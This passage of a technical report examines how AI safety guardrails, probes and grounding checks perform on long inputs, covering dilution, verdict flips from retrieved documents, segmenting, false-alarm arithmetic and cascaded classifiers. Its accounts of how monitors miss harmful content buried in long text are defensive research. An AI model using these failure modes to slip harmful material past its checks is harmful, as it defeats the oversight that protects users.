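The 256-token cut hurt detection of harmful content surprisingly little. The encoder alone scored 0.785 on long texts, far above the hidden-state branch. Ronchetti found signs of harm at the beginning, middle and end of these texts, so the first 256 tokens were usually enough. Because the harm was spread throughout, the test can't show how well kNNGuard would find a single harmful passage in an otherwise harmless document.

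Ronchetti then tried several repairs, none of which required training. The table shows AUROC on texts over 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two models. Each of the last two rows adds a change to the method in the row above it.

| Version of kNNGuard | Harmful content, hidden states | Harmful content, both branches | Hallucinations, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.721 | 0.556 |
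| Short and long examples in one set | 0.672 | 0.876 | 0.570 |
| Separate sets for short and long texts | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.607 |
| Plus an encoder that accepts the whole text | 0.722 | 0.828 | 0.607 |
| Plus a score every 256 tokens, averaging the top two | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.562 |

On harmful content, separate sets of examples gave the best combined result, added no delay and left the results on short texts unchanged. Replacing the encoder made the combined score worse. The old encoder compared 256 tokens with 256 tokens, while the new one compared whole texts of very different lengths. So removing a length limit doesn't always help if the check hasn't been adapted to the longer input.

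No fix raised the hallucination score above 0.607 on long texts. Scoring every 256 tokens lowered it, because the answer comes at the end and the earlier scores don't reflect it. On texts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, using one mixed set of examples raised the hidden-state score from 0.710 to 0.853, but using separate sets lowered it to 0.649. The sentence encoder performed close to chance at every length, including on texts short enough to fit whole. It measures similarity of meaning, and an answer with 25 days of leave is very similar to one with 20. Ronchetti recommends switching the encoder off for this task.

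The hallucination figures probably overstate the effect of length. The short examples came from one collection of questions and the long ones from two others, so subject matter changed along with length. The longest text in either test had 6,459 tokens, about a twelfth of the law firm's contract.

### Verdicts that change with one extra document

A small amount of extra text can change a guardrail's verdict. Chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) routinely add such text, because they fetch documents to help answer a question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia extracts. Three of the guardrails were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, prompted to act as guardrails.

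Adding the extracts changed the verdict on 10.9% of the questions on average, with individual guardrails ranging from 3% to 24%. Some changes were corrections, but overall the share of harmful questions the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. The team also had the guardrails judge 54,179 chatbot responses, each with and without the extracts alongside the question, and 8.4% of verdicts changed. These responses had no labels to check the verdicts against, so the figure shows inconsistency but not necessarily error. On 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous, the extracts changed about 14% of verdicts.

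Most of the flips occurred with just one extract. When gpt-oss-20b judged responses, its flip rate was 12.4% with one extract and 15.5% with eight, and most of the other guardrails changed even less. An extract has at least 1,000 characters, about 170 words, so even one can dilute a short question. But if dilution were the only cause, the flip rate should keep rising as more extracts are added. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that guardrails' judgments change because the format is unfamiliar.

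Four of the five guardrails flipped less often with random extracts than with relevant ones when judging responses, but Llama Guard 4 flipped more often with random extracts when judging questions. Chen and colleagues found that related filler slightly improved detection. These findings are compatible because a flip can go in either direction. Together they mean that testing a guardrail with random filler may not show how it behaves with the documents a chatbot retrieves.

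She and colleagues tried telling the guardrails to ignore any retrieved documents. This modestly reduced flips for three of the five guardrails when they judged questions, and for all five when they judged responses. To check questions, a developer can more simply send the guardrail the question without the documents, though the documents then need a separate check.

### How well general models use long inputs

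The largest general models have become much better at finding things in long texts. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a retrieval test with eight planted items when inputs were 256,000 to 512,000 tokens long, and 96.3% when they were up to a million. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% at the same lengths. Even a 256,000-token input is more than three times as long as an 80,000-token contract.

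A retrieval test specifies what the model should look for, though, whereas a guardrail must detect violations using only a list of forbidden categories. Some checks also involve more than finding a passage. To decide whether a payment was late, for example, a model may have to work out which date applies after four amendments to the contract.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on this harder kind of work, with inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some tasks require the model to track a changing situation, such as where balls end up after someone swaps the cups that hide them, or what a file contains after many edits. Others require it to learn a pattern from many examples, such as a chess player's style. Models that scored almost perfectly on retrieval did much worse on these tasks, and some lost up to 80% of their performance between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000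 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple guessing strategies on three of the tracking tasks. The researchers told the models not to write code, which could have solved some of these tasks easily, and did not test GPT-6 Astra.

Difficulty matters even when length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested several leading models on synthetic tasks fixed at 128,000 tokens. They did well at first, but their performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), most models declined sharply on problems needing more than ten deductive steps, although the inputs were well within their context windows. Those inputs grew longer with the number of steps, so the decline can't be attributed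 to length alone. A model that reliably finds a clause in a long contract may still fail to combine it correctly with six others.

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with a guardrail. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, much as a guardrail chooses between safe and unsafe. The accuracy of one such model, Jev, on long-document questions fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. The longer documents came with different questions, which may have been harder. A more controlled test placed one supporting sentence in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and Jev's accuracy was lowest, at 80.4%, when that sentence was near the middle. Two large general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, had the same weakness. Limiting a model to a few possible answers apparently doesn't make a long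 input easier to use.

### Larger guardrails and reasoning guardrails

The best guardrail in Chen and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard, was the largest of the 13 and reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. But the other results don't consistently favor larger models or models that reason first. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, did worse at full length than the smaller Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard, which has 7 billion parameters and gives its verdict without reasoning first, came second.

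GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 can be compared more closely because both derive from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving its verdict, caught 44.5% of unsafe passages at full length, compared with 14.5% for Llama Guard 3. But GuardReasoner had started much higher, and its detection rate still fell by 44 points, compared with 52 for Llama Guard 3. NemotronReasoning, a smaller reasoning guardrail, fell to 14.6%. Reasoning may raise a guardrail's initial detection rate without doing much to stop the decline.

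More reasoning from the same model has helped little. When She et al. switched gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning effort, its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for responses. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b ran out of its token allowance and gave no verdict in around 20% of cases. Yen et al. saw similar failures in general models, some of which used up their allowance by writing out every swap of the cups. Raising the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it further did not. An operator who increases reasoning effort should count how often the check returns no verdict.

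Chen and colleagues tested no models larger than 20 billion parameters. A model as good at retrieval as GPT-6 Astra might keep finding planted passages well beyond 80,000 tokens, but its retrieval scores don't establish that. Those scores are also irrelevant to a company whose guardrail is one of the small models in the table, however capable its chatbot is.

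## Reading the document whole or in segments

Checking a document in separate segments reduces dilution. An 80,000-token contract, at about 60,000 words, splits into 118 segments of 512 words. A 100-word threat makes up about 20% of a segment, compared with 0.17% of the whole contract. But each segment gets its own verdict, and any of the 118 verdicts can be a false alarm.

A third arrangement uses a cheap first pass to pick out suspicious passages, which a better check then examines.

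| | One pass over the whole | Separate segments | First pass, then a better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Falls with dilution, but the check can connect distant passages | Close to short-text recall if the violation fits in one segment | No higher than the share of violations the first pass selects |
| False alarms | One verdict per document | Rise with the number of segments | The second check can remove many of them |
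| Cost | Reads the document and the instructions once | Reads the instructions again with every segment | Low if the first pass selects little |
| Delay | Grows with the document | Short if segments run at the same time | Short for most documents, longer for suspicious ones |

When a document is checked in segments, most of the tokens processed can come from repeating the guardrail's instructions with each segment. If the instructions take 500 tokens, checking the contract in 118 segments instead of whole raises the total from 80,500 tokens to 139,000. With a 10,000-token policy, the total rises from 90,000 tokens to 1.26 million, 14 times as much, unless the software can process the policy once and reuse the result.

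An operator has to split a long document when the detector can't take it whole. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a detector of planted instructions that accepts only 512 tokens at a time, and it recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the segments in parallel. An 80,000-token contract would need 157 segments.

### What segmenting recovered in tests

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which needs retraining, on six of their 15 guardrails. The first cuts the text into non-overlapping segments of 64 to 512 words and labels the whole text unsafe if the guardrail flags any segment.

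The second remedy, attention-head sharpening, works inside the guardrail. In the attention heads that best pick out unsafe passages, it divides the raw attention scores by a number below one before the model converts them to weights. Dividing by 0.5 squares the ratio between any two weights. If each token in a 100-token unsafe passage had 20 times the weight of a filler token, that ratio would rise to 400, and the passage's share of attention among 40,000 filler tokens would rise from under 5% to 50%. The method adjusts at most 10% of the heads, so the effect on the verdict is much smaller. It also requires access to the model's internals, while segmenting works with any guardrail.

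The best settings varied with length, so the team built a lookup table for each guardrail, with separate entries for prompts and responses at each of eight lengths. The guardrail first reads the text whole. If it flags the text, the text stays flagged. Otherwise the software applies the setting in the table, which may be to do nothing more.

The table below gives the average gain across five test sets, in percentage points. The measure is unsafe recall for the two sets that contain only unsafe texts, and the F1 score for the other three. F1 combines unsafe recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe.

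| Guardrail | Gain from segmenting | Gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 40.0 | 26.8 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 40.0 | 28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Average | 21.8 | 12.6 |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen gained almost nothing from segmenting, largely because their scores were already the highest. About 18 of the 22.7 points that YuFeng-XGuard gained came from the test set with inputs of up to 58,000 words, where its recall rose from 11% to 100%. Without segmenting, it had rarely given a readable verdict on that set. All six guardrails reached 100% recall there with segmenting. But each input contained harmful text throughout, so they had many chances to find some, and the set has no safe texts to reveal false alarms.

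Segmenting used 1.4 times as many tokens as a single pass at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768. Sharpening used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. One fixed setting for all lengths raised the five-set average from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full lookup table raised it only slightly further, to 83.6, so an operator can reasonably start with a single segment size.

The main drawback is more false alarms. On the planted-passage test, the false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with segmenting and to 21.9% with sharpening. For every 1,000 harmless documents, staff would have to review another 125 with segmenting. Segment size matters here, as the results for the longest texts (32,768 words) show. These figures are for segmenting alone, without the lookup table.

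| Segment size | Segments | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 words | 64 | 34.9% | 77.5 |
| 256 words | 128 | 45.4% | 78.1 |
| 128 words | 256 | 57.7% | 77.4 |
| 64 words | 512 | 75.5% | 76.1 |

The F1 score barely changes while false alarms more than double. About 58% of the texts in this test are unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged every text would get an F1 score of 73. In a company where one document in a hundred is unsafe, the setting in the last row would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

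Larger segments do raise recall, though. The scores for 512-word segments imply an unsafe recall of nearly 80%, compared with 29% when the same six guardrails read the texts whole, but false alarms rose from 16% to 35%. Chen and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal false alarm rates, so part of the gain may come from flagging more texts.

Their choice of filler also favours segmenting, because they had screened the Wikipedia text with guardrails, and a real contract gets no such cleaning. Every extra segment of screened filler is unusually unlikely to cause a false alarm, so the rates above are probably too low for ordinary text. (The safe passages in the test pull the other way, since many come from collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous.)

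The smaller test with other filler is somewhat reassuring, because the paper describes no screening for it. Segmenting raised the F1 score from 47 to 71 with chat conversations, from 68 to 80 with computer code and from 57 to 74 with Chinese Wikipedia. It evidently finds more unsafe passages in these texts too, but Chen and colleagues give no false alarm rates for them, so we don't know how many harmless documents it would flag. The sample was balanced between safe and unsafe passages, so flagging everything would score about 67, not far below the result for conversations.

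### How false alarms add up

Suppose the guardrail wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability p, and errors in different segments are independent. A harmless document of N segments passes only if all N pass, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the contract's 118 segments, the results are:

| False alarm rate per segment | Share of harmless documents flagged |
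|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 11% |
| 0.0085% | 1% |

The last row comes from solving the formula for p, as *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) does. For documents to have a false alarm rate of α, each segment needs a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N). For the contract, that is one false alarm in nearly 12,000 segments. The guardrails in Chen and colleagues' study had false alarm rates of 4% to 33% on 256-word texts. Those texts were harder than ordinary contract clauses, but the gap is still very large.

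Errors are rarely independent. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on detecting watermarks in AI-written text, describes how this affects repeated tests. Extra tests don't raise the overall chance of a false alarm if the errors always coincide, and they raise it most if the errors are independent. For a guardrail, errors may coincide because some documents are difficult throughout. Imagine that 5% of a firm's contracts concern weapons and the guardrail wrongly flags a fifth of their segments, but never flags a segment of any other contract. The average rate is still 1% per segment, but only 5% of contracts raise an alarm, instead of the 69% that would if errors were independent.

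The document rate can also be higher than it would be if segments were flagged independently. If every contract contains the same standard clause on terrorism and the guardrail always flags it, the guardrail flags every contract, even though the rate per segment is only 0.85%. The document rate can never exceed the segment rate multiplied by the number of segments, so at a segment rate of 0.0085% it is at most 1%.

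Chen and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms on different segments overlapped considerably. With 512-word segments, the false alarm rate was 14.2% for one segment, 22.2% for eight and 34.9% for 64. If the errors were independent, the rise from one segment to eight would imply a rate of about 64% at 64 segments. Averaging over six guardrails may explain part of the gap between this estimate and the measured rate, since a few error-prone guardrails can produce most of the false alarms when there are few segments.

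The operator therefore can't tell from a segment rate how many documents a check will flag, and has to run whole harmless documents of the usual kind and length through it. If the guardrail gives scores, the operator can then use those documents to set the threshold. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) did this for a detector of instructions planted in web pages. The detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the page. With a threshold chosen on whole pages to keep false alarms low, it wrongly flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of pages, depending on their format. A threshold that suits short pages would be too low for a 160-page contract, because the contract has many more windows that could score high.

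A stricter threshold lowers recall, and there may be no good compromise. *LongPIBench* (2026) found that detectors missed fewer planted instructions with smaller segments but raised more false alarms, and that no segment size balanced the two well.

Many guardrails return only a label, so the operator can't adjust a threshold. The operator could instead hold back a document only when at least two segments are flagged. If errors are independent, this would cut the false-positive rate per document from 69% to 33% when the rate per segment is 1%, and from 11% to 0.6% when it is 0.1%. But it would also miss any violation confined to one segment, which segmenting is meant to catch.

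### Where to cut

Cutting a document into segments can split a harmful passage. If the software cuts every 512 words regardless of content, it will split a 100-word threat about 19% of the time, and the guardrail may flag neither half.

Overlap prevents this by repeating the end of one segment at the start of the next. A passage no longer than the overlap always appears whole in at least one segment. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* documents a tool that checks chatbot answers as the model writes them. By default, the tool checks 200 new tokens at a time plus 50 from the previous segment, which is enough overlap to keep passages of up to about 37 words whole. Larger segments mean fewer checks but a longer wait. To shorten the wait, the tool by default shows users each segment before checking it, so it can block the rest of an answer but not the part they have already read.

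With an overlap of 100 words, the contract would need 146 segments instead of 118. If each segment had a 1% false alarm rate and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the document would rise from 69% to 77%. The true increase would be smaller because neighbouring segments share text.

In document search, *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) found no measurable benefit from overlaps of 10% to 20% between segments. This result may not carry over to guardrails, because a search system can often find the same information elsewhere in its collection, while a guardrail may have only one passage to find.

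The other approach is to cut the document at its section boundaries. *StrucChunk* (2026) compared this with ordinary splitting on two legal texts, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a code of criminal procedure. Cutting at section boundaries kept every section whole, which ordinary splitting couldn't guarantee for any section. It also produced 40% fewer segments for the GDPR, though slightly more for the criminal code.

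Keeping sections whole should help a guardrail, because a prohibition and its exceptions usually appear in the same clause. The evidence, again from search, is mixed. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) cites one comparison in which grouping paragraphs scored about 0.46 on a ranking measure and fixed-length cuts scored under 0.25. It also cites a study that found the benefits of cutting by meaning too inconsistent to justify the extra computation. Contracts are easy to cut at clauses because the clauses are already numbered. The software will still need to split long schedules further, and it can group short clauses together.

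### Meaning that spans several segments

Overlapping the segments or choosing the cuts carefully doesn't help when the evidence is far apart. Suppose one of the landlord's letters mentions which school the tenant's daughter attends, and another, 40 pages later, remarks that children walking home alone sometimes have accidents. The letters look like a threat when read together, but no segment contains both, so each might pass the check.

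*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) measured a related failure in a grounding check. When the software compared an answer with each source passage separately, it blocked correct answers that combined facts from several passages, because no single passage supported the whole answer. Joining the passages before the comparison cut the rate of these errors from 11% to 6%. A harmful-content check that reads segments separately has the same weakness but makes the opposite error, missing violations that no single segment shows.

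Missing context can also cause false alarms. A staff handbook may quote abusive messages as examples of misconduct. If the sentence introducing them is in the previous segment, the guardrail receives the messages without that explanation and may flag them.

Adding the section heading and any relevant definitions to each segment helps with the handbook, but it doesn't help with the letters unless the software can identify which facts belong together. For the letters, the guardrail also has to read the documents whole, as it does before any segmenting in Chen and colleagues' procedure. It may still miss the connection between the facts, because models combine scattered information poorly in long inputs, but checking the segments separately has no chance of finding it.

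Chatbot answers have the same problem on a smaller scale, since an answer may look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate checks of the prompt and the answer with a single check that judges the answer together with the conversation. An operator who splits a long answer should therefore send the user's question with every segment.

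### Reading the whole document but scoring small parts

If a guardrail gives numeric scores, there are other ways to combine them than flagging a document whenever any one segment is flagged. Averaging all the scores is a poor choice because it dilutes a high score again. If one segment scores 0.90 and the other 117 score 0.05, the average is 0.057. The maximum keeps the high score but is sensitive to a single error. Averaging the two highest scores is a compromise, and it did slightly better than the maximum in Ronchetti's tests of kNNGuard on long harmful texts (an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.815).

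Formulas more elaborate than the maximum seem to add little. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the maximum with seven alternatives for detecting hallucinations from a model's internal states, including several that learn how much weight to give each token. Only log-sum-exp beat the maximum on both models tested, by 0.1 and 1.3 points. It is a softened maximum in which several fairly high scores can add up. The study combined scores for tokens within an answer, so it is only indirect evidence about combining scores for segments of a document.

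Small parts of a document can be scored without cutting the text. As a language model processes the document, it computes a hidden state at every token, and each hidden state can draw on everything that came before. A probe is a small classifier that turns these states into scores. It adds almost no computation, since the model has already computed the states.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained most of the probes and set all their thresholds on shorter inputs, then tested them on harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens and on similarly constructed prompts that contained a harmful request. These prompts consisted mostly of code, with the request at the start, at the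 end or just before the last block of code.

| Method | How it combines token scores | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same kind of probe, using maximums | Highest score in each attention head, added up | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
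| Attention probe trained on long inputs | Weighted average, with learned weights | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | None, gives a verdict directly | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to classify | None, gives a verdict directly | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The averages missed the request because the surrounding code diluted its scores. The maximums caught every request but flagged 44% of harmless prompts. This is much as the arithmetic for segments would suggest, since a few of 900,000 tokens are likely to score high by chance. Averaging over 10 neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum removes many of these chance high scores, because a real request raises the scores of several tokens in a row. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores over 16 tokens in training for the same reason.

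Training on long inputs worked about as well as the rolling average but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Flash-Lite, a smaller general model, missed over half of the long harmful requests, while a probe that takes almost no resources to run missed 3%. So how a check combines its evidence can matter more than the size of the model that classifies.

These results cover only one kind of harm, and a request for help with an attack may stand out more in ordinary code than a hidden clause does in a contract. All the methods missed some requests that the testers had disguised. Kramár and colleagues report wide error margins and do not claim that any one of their best probes is better than the others. Google has used the findings in its own Gemini products. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, so a company that runs a downloadable model could train a similar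 probe, but a customer of a closed service could not.

### A cheap first pass

A probe can also be used to select inputs for a more expensive check. In Kramár and colleagues' combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a general model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 8% of the inputs, the system had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error overlapped. The combination could outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

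Anthropic tested a similar arrangement on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a probe monitored every conversation and sent about 5.5% to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one large classifier on every conversation. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first pass because they only trigger another check. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags. Most of these conversations were presumably far shorter than a contract.

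The same idea reduces the false alarms from segmenting. If the first check wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, an average of 1.2 segments per harmless contract go to the second check. If that check wrongly confirms 1% of them, the system flags about 1.2% of harmless contracts instead of 69%. But guardrails often wrongly flag the same text. If the second check confirms 10%, the system flags about 11% of harmless contracts.

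Recall can only fall at each stage. If the first pass selects 90% of violations and the second check confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The first pass should therefore have a low threshold, and the operator should regularly send a random sample of unselected segments to the second check to see what the first pass misses.

Google's and Anthropic's systems send the whole input or conversation to the second check, which preserves the context. With an 80,000-token contract, however, the second check would have the same dilution problem the first pass was meant to avoid. Sending only the flagged segment could leave out the sentence that explains it. For the contract, a sensible middle course is to send the flagged clause with its neighbours, the definitions it uses and any other flagged clauses, so that the second check can judge them together.

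## Checking an answer against a long source document

A harmful-content filter has to examine every part of a contract, because a threat could appear anywhere and in any wording. A grounding check can narrow its search because it already has the chatbot's answer and can look for clauses that would support or contradict it. Grounding checks for long sources usually split the answer into claims, search the source for passages that bear on each claim, decide whether those passages support it, and combine the verdicts.

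Suppose a client of the law firm wants to leave an 80,000-token service contract that is five months old. The firm's chatbot makes four claims in its answer: the client can leave at any time, it must give 30 days' written notice, the exit fee is £24,000, and nothing in the contract stops the client from hiring the supplier's staff afterwards.

| Claim | What the contract contains | What the check has to read |
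|---|---|---|
| Notice is 30 days, in writing | Clause 14.2 says so | One sentence |
| The exit fee is £24,000 | Clause 14.5 sets the fee at three monthly charges, clause 1 defines the monthly charge by reference to Schedule 3, and Schedule 3 gives £8,000 | Three distant passages |
| The client can leave at any time | Clause 14.1 says so, but Schedule 6 rules out leaving in the first year | The rule and its exception |
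| Nothing restricts hiring the supplier's staff | No clause on the subject | The whole contract |

The client can't in fact leave yet, so the check should hold the answer back.

### Splitting the answer

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for scientific peer review, which checks whether reviewers' statements about a paper match the paper itself. The pipeline uses Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, to split the reviews into claims. Against a reference list of claims, Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of 0.71, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.92. Qwen3-4B's precision was 0.89, which implies that it missed roughly two in five of the claims on the list.

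A missed claim is dangerous because no later step will check it. If the splitter drops "at any time" from the chatbot's first sentence, the remaining claims are all true and the wrong answer passes. Splitting can also make a correct answer false, as when "The client can leave at any time after the first year" becomes "the client can leave at any time". Each claim also has to make sense alone, because a search for "it must be in writing" is unlikely to find the right passage.

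The length of the source has little direct effect on this step, but people tend to want longer answers about longer documents, and the splitter can drop more claims from a longer answer.

### Finding the passages

Suppose the search finds each passage it needs 95% of the time, and its misses are independent. It finds the notice clause 95% of the time, but all three passages behind the exit fee only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. The notice, the fee and the right to leave depend on six passages between them, and the search finds all six about 74% of the time, before counting any errors by the judge.

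Even 95% is probably too high for the harder passages. Clause 14.5 mentions an exit fee, so a search for the fee should find it. But the line in Schedule 3 might read only "Monthly charge: £8,000", which has almost nothing in common with a claim about £24,000. The search is more likely to miss such a line in a longer contract, because it returns the same small number of results from a larger set of clauses.

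Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues measured the search step on 500 claims taken directly from papers, so they knew which section supported each one. Their best search method put that section among its top ten passages for only 53% of the claims. With the same method, o4-mini still correctly accepted 90% of the claims, so other passages must often have been good enough. That is plausible for scientific papers, which repeat their main points in the abstract and conclusion, but less so for contracts, which may state a term only once.

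Claims also tend to need more evidence than one might expect. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a paper on checking citations, reports that human annotators marked an average of 7.27 supporting sentences per claim, though some were redundant. Its retriever is a language model that considers all the cited paper's sentences together instead of scoring each one separately. Another remedy is to retrieve larger pieces. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes an entry in a fact-checking competition that gave its model up to 60,000 characters of source text per claim, which is less than a fifth of the contract. The entry's developers credit this amount of text for much of their advantage over systems that worked with single sentences.

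The effect of a failed search depends on which passage it misses. Without Schedule 3, the check can't confirm the exit fee and will probably hold back a correct claim. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), which tested a checker of spoken claims about traffic law, shows how common this is. The checker made 28 errors on 141 claims. In 23 of them, it wrongly answered that the source didn't cover the claim, and 13 of those followed a failed search. If the search misses Schedule 6, however, the check is likely to approve a wrong claim.

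### Judging the claim

The judge can be a large general model or a small claim checker, which specialises in deciding whether a passage supports a statement. *MiniCheck* (2024) made small checkers popular with a 770-million-parameter model that matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. A later version has 7 billion parameters and a context window of 32,000 tokens.

Giving the judge more text around each passage can help. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested the larger MiniCheck and five other automatic measures on summaries of long documents, including human-written summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments averaging about 10,800 tokens. On these, MiniCheck's average score rose from 0.47 when it compared each summary sentence with single sentences from the judgment to 0.60 when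 it also used two neighbouring sentences on each side. Higher scores were better because the summaries were presumably accurate. But the test included no deliberately wrong summaries, and wider passages might raise the scores of false claims too.

Too much irrelevant text can make a model less accurate at checking claims. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) put the correct evidence for each claim into filler of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. On one set of claims, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time with only the evidence and 62% with none. With the evidence halfway through 16,384 tokens, it was right 52% of the time, which is worse than with no document. The larger Qwen3-32B was right 82% of the time with only the evidence and 76% to 83% with the evidence halfway through the filler, depending on length.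 The filler came from an encyclopedia article about llamas, which is easier to ignore than 150 pages of similar clauses.

Judges can also be too strict. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues examined 150 cases in which their pipeline had failed to accept a true claim. In 55% of them, the judge had the right passage but required some detail, such as an exact count, to be repeated word for word. Failed searches caused 36%, and unreadable output caused the other 9%.

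Negation causes errors at any length, and it is common in contracts. Mujahid and colleagues found that MiniCheck was fairly stable when they reworded summaries, except when they introduced logically equivalent negations ("not uncommon" for "common"). In *CLAIMGATE*, a version that asked for an immediate verdict made 13 serious errors, calling a true claim false or a false one true. Most involved phrases such as "can't", "don't need" or "only". A second version restated the claim and quoted the relevant sentence from the source before comparing the two. It made five serious errors. Its overall accuracy was the same because it declined to give a verdict more often, which is better for a law firm than getting a wrong verdict.

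*ThinknCheck* (2026), which introduced small checkers that write out their reasoning, found that they were most accurate with medium-length explanations and less accurate with very short or very long ones.

### Exceptions and missing clauses

The claim that the client can leave at any time matches clause 14.1 almost word for word. A judge given only this clause will approve the claim, and a better judge will approve it with more confidence.

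Some otherwise sensible ways to save money have this weakness. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a check that divides sources into chunks of 15 sentences and retrieves the best five. If a small model is more than 99% confident that a chunk supports the claim, the check approves the claim immediately. A large model judges only the remaining claims. This works well for the claim about the notice period, but the small model would probably approve the claim about the right to leave, so the large model would not judge it.

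A second search can look for limits on the claim, using terms like "minimum period" or "subject to", and the software can follow cross-references from each clause it finds. Both steps can miss Schedule 6, because clause 14.1 may not refer to it and the schedule may use different words. Giving one judge the whole contract at least ensures that it receives both the rule and the exception.

Claims of absence are harder still to check, because there is no supporting passage to retrieve. When a search for "hiring the supplier's staff" finds nothing, the contract may have no such clause, or the clause may be worded as "non-solicitation of personnel". The whole contract has to be checked before the claim can be approved. One way is to go through it in segments and ask the judge whether each one restricts hiring. A single "yes" disproves the claim, but a "no" for every segment is only as reliable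 as the judge's ability to recognise such a clause.

Models also mistake a document's silence on a point for a denial. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) applied 58 scenarios to each of ten insurance contracts. The most common mistake was to conclude that a contract denied cover when it had no clause on the matter. A check therefore needs a separate verdict for "the source doesn't address this". *ContractEval* (2025) has a useful format, in which a model is given a full contract and a question and must either quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause".

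*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler kind of absence. Models received an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and had to identify the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick found nearly every line inserted into poems, with F1 scores of about 99%. When the team removed lines instead, their scores were 74%, 30% and 33%, even though the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues suspect that attention works poorly here because a gap contains no tokens to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results considerably. The scores are out of date, because these models are from early 2025 and today's are much stronger. A list of clauses to look for might still help as the placeholders did, by giving the model something definite to check.

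### Combining the verdicts

The natural rule is to approve an answer only if every claim passes. Averaging the claims' scores would let three true claims outweigh the false one about leaving at any time, just as averaging segment scores hides a single bad segment.

But wrong rejections add up over claims, as false alarms do over segments. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will hold back 19% of correct answers that contain four claims and 87% of correct summaries that contain 40. The operator can reduce the harm by showing the user which claims failed instead of withholding the entire answer. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues designed their pipeline for this kind of use. It displays the passages behind each verdict so that an editor can overrule it.

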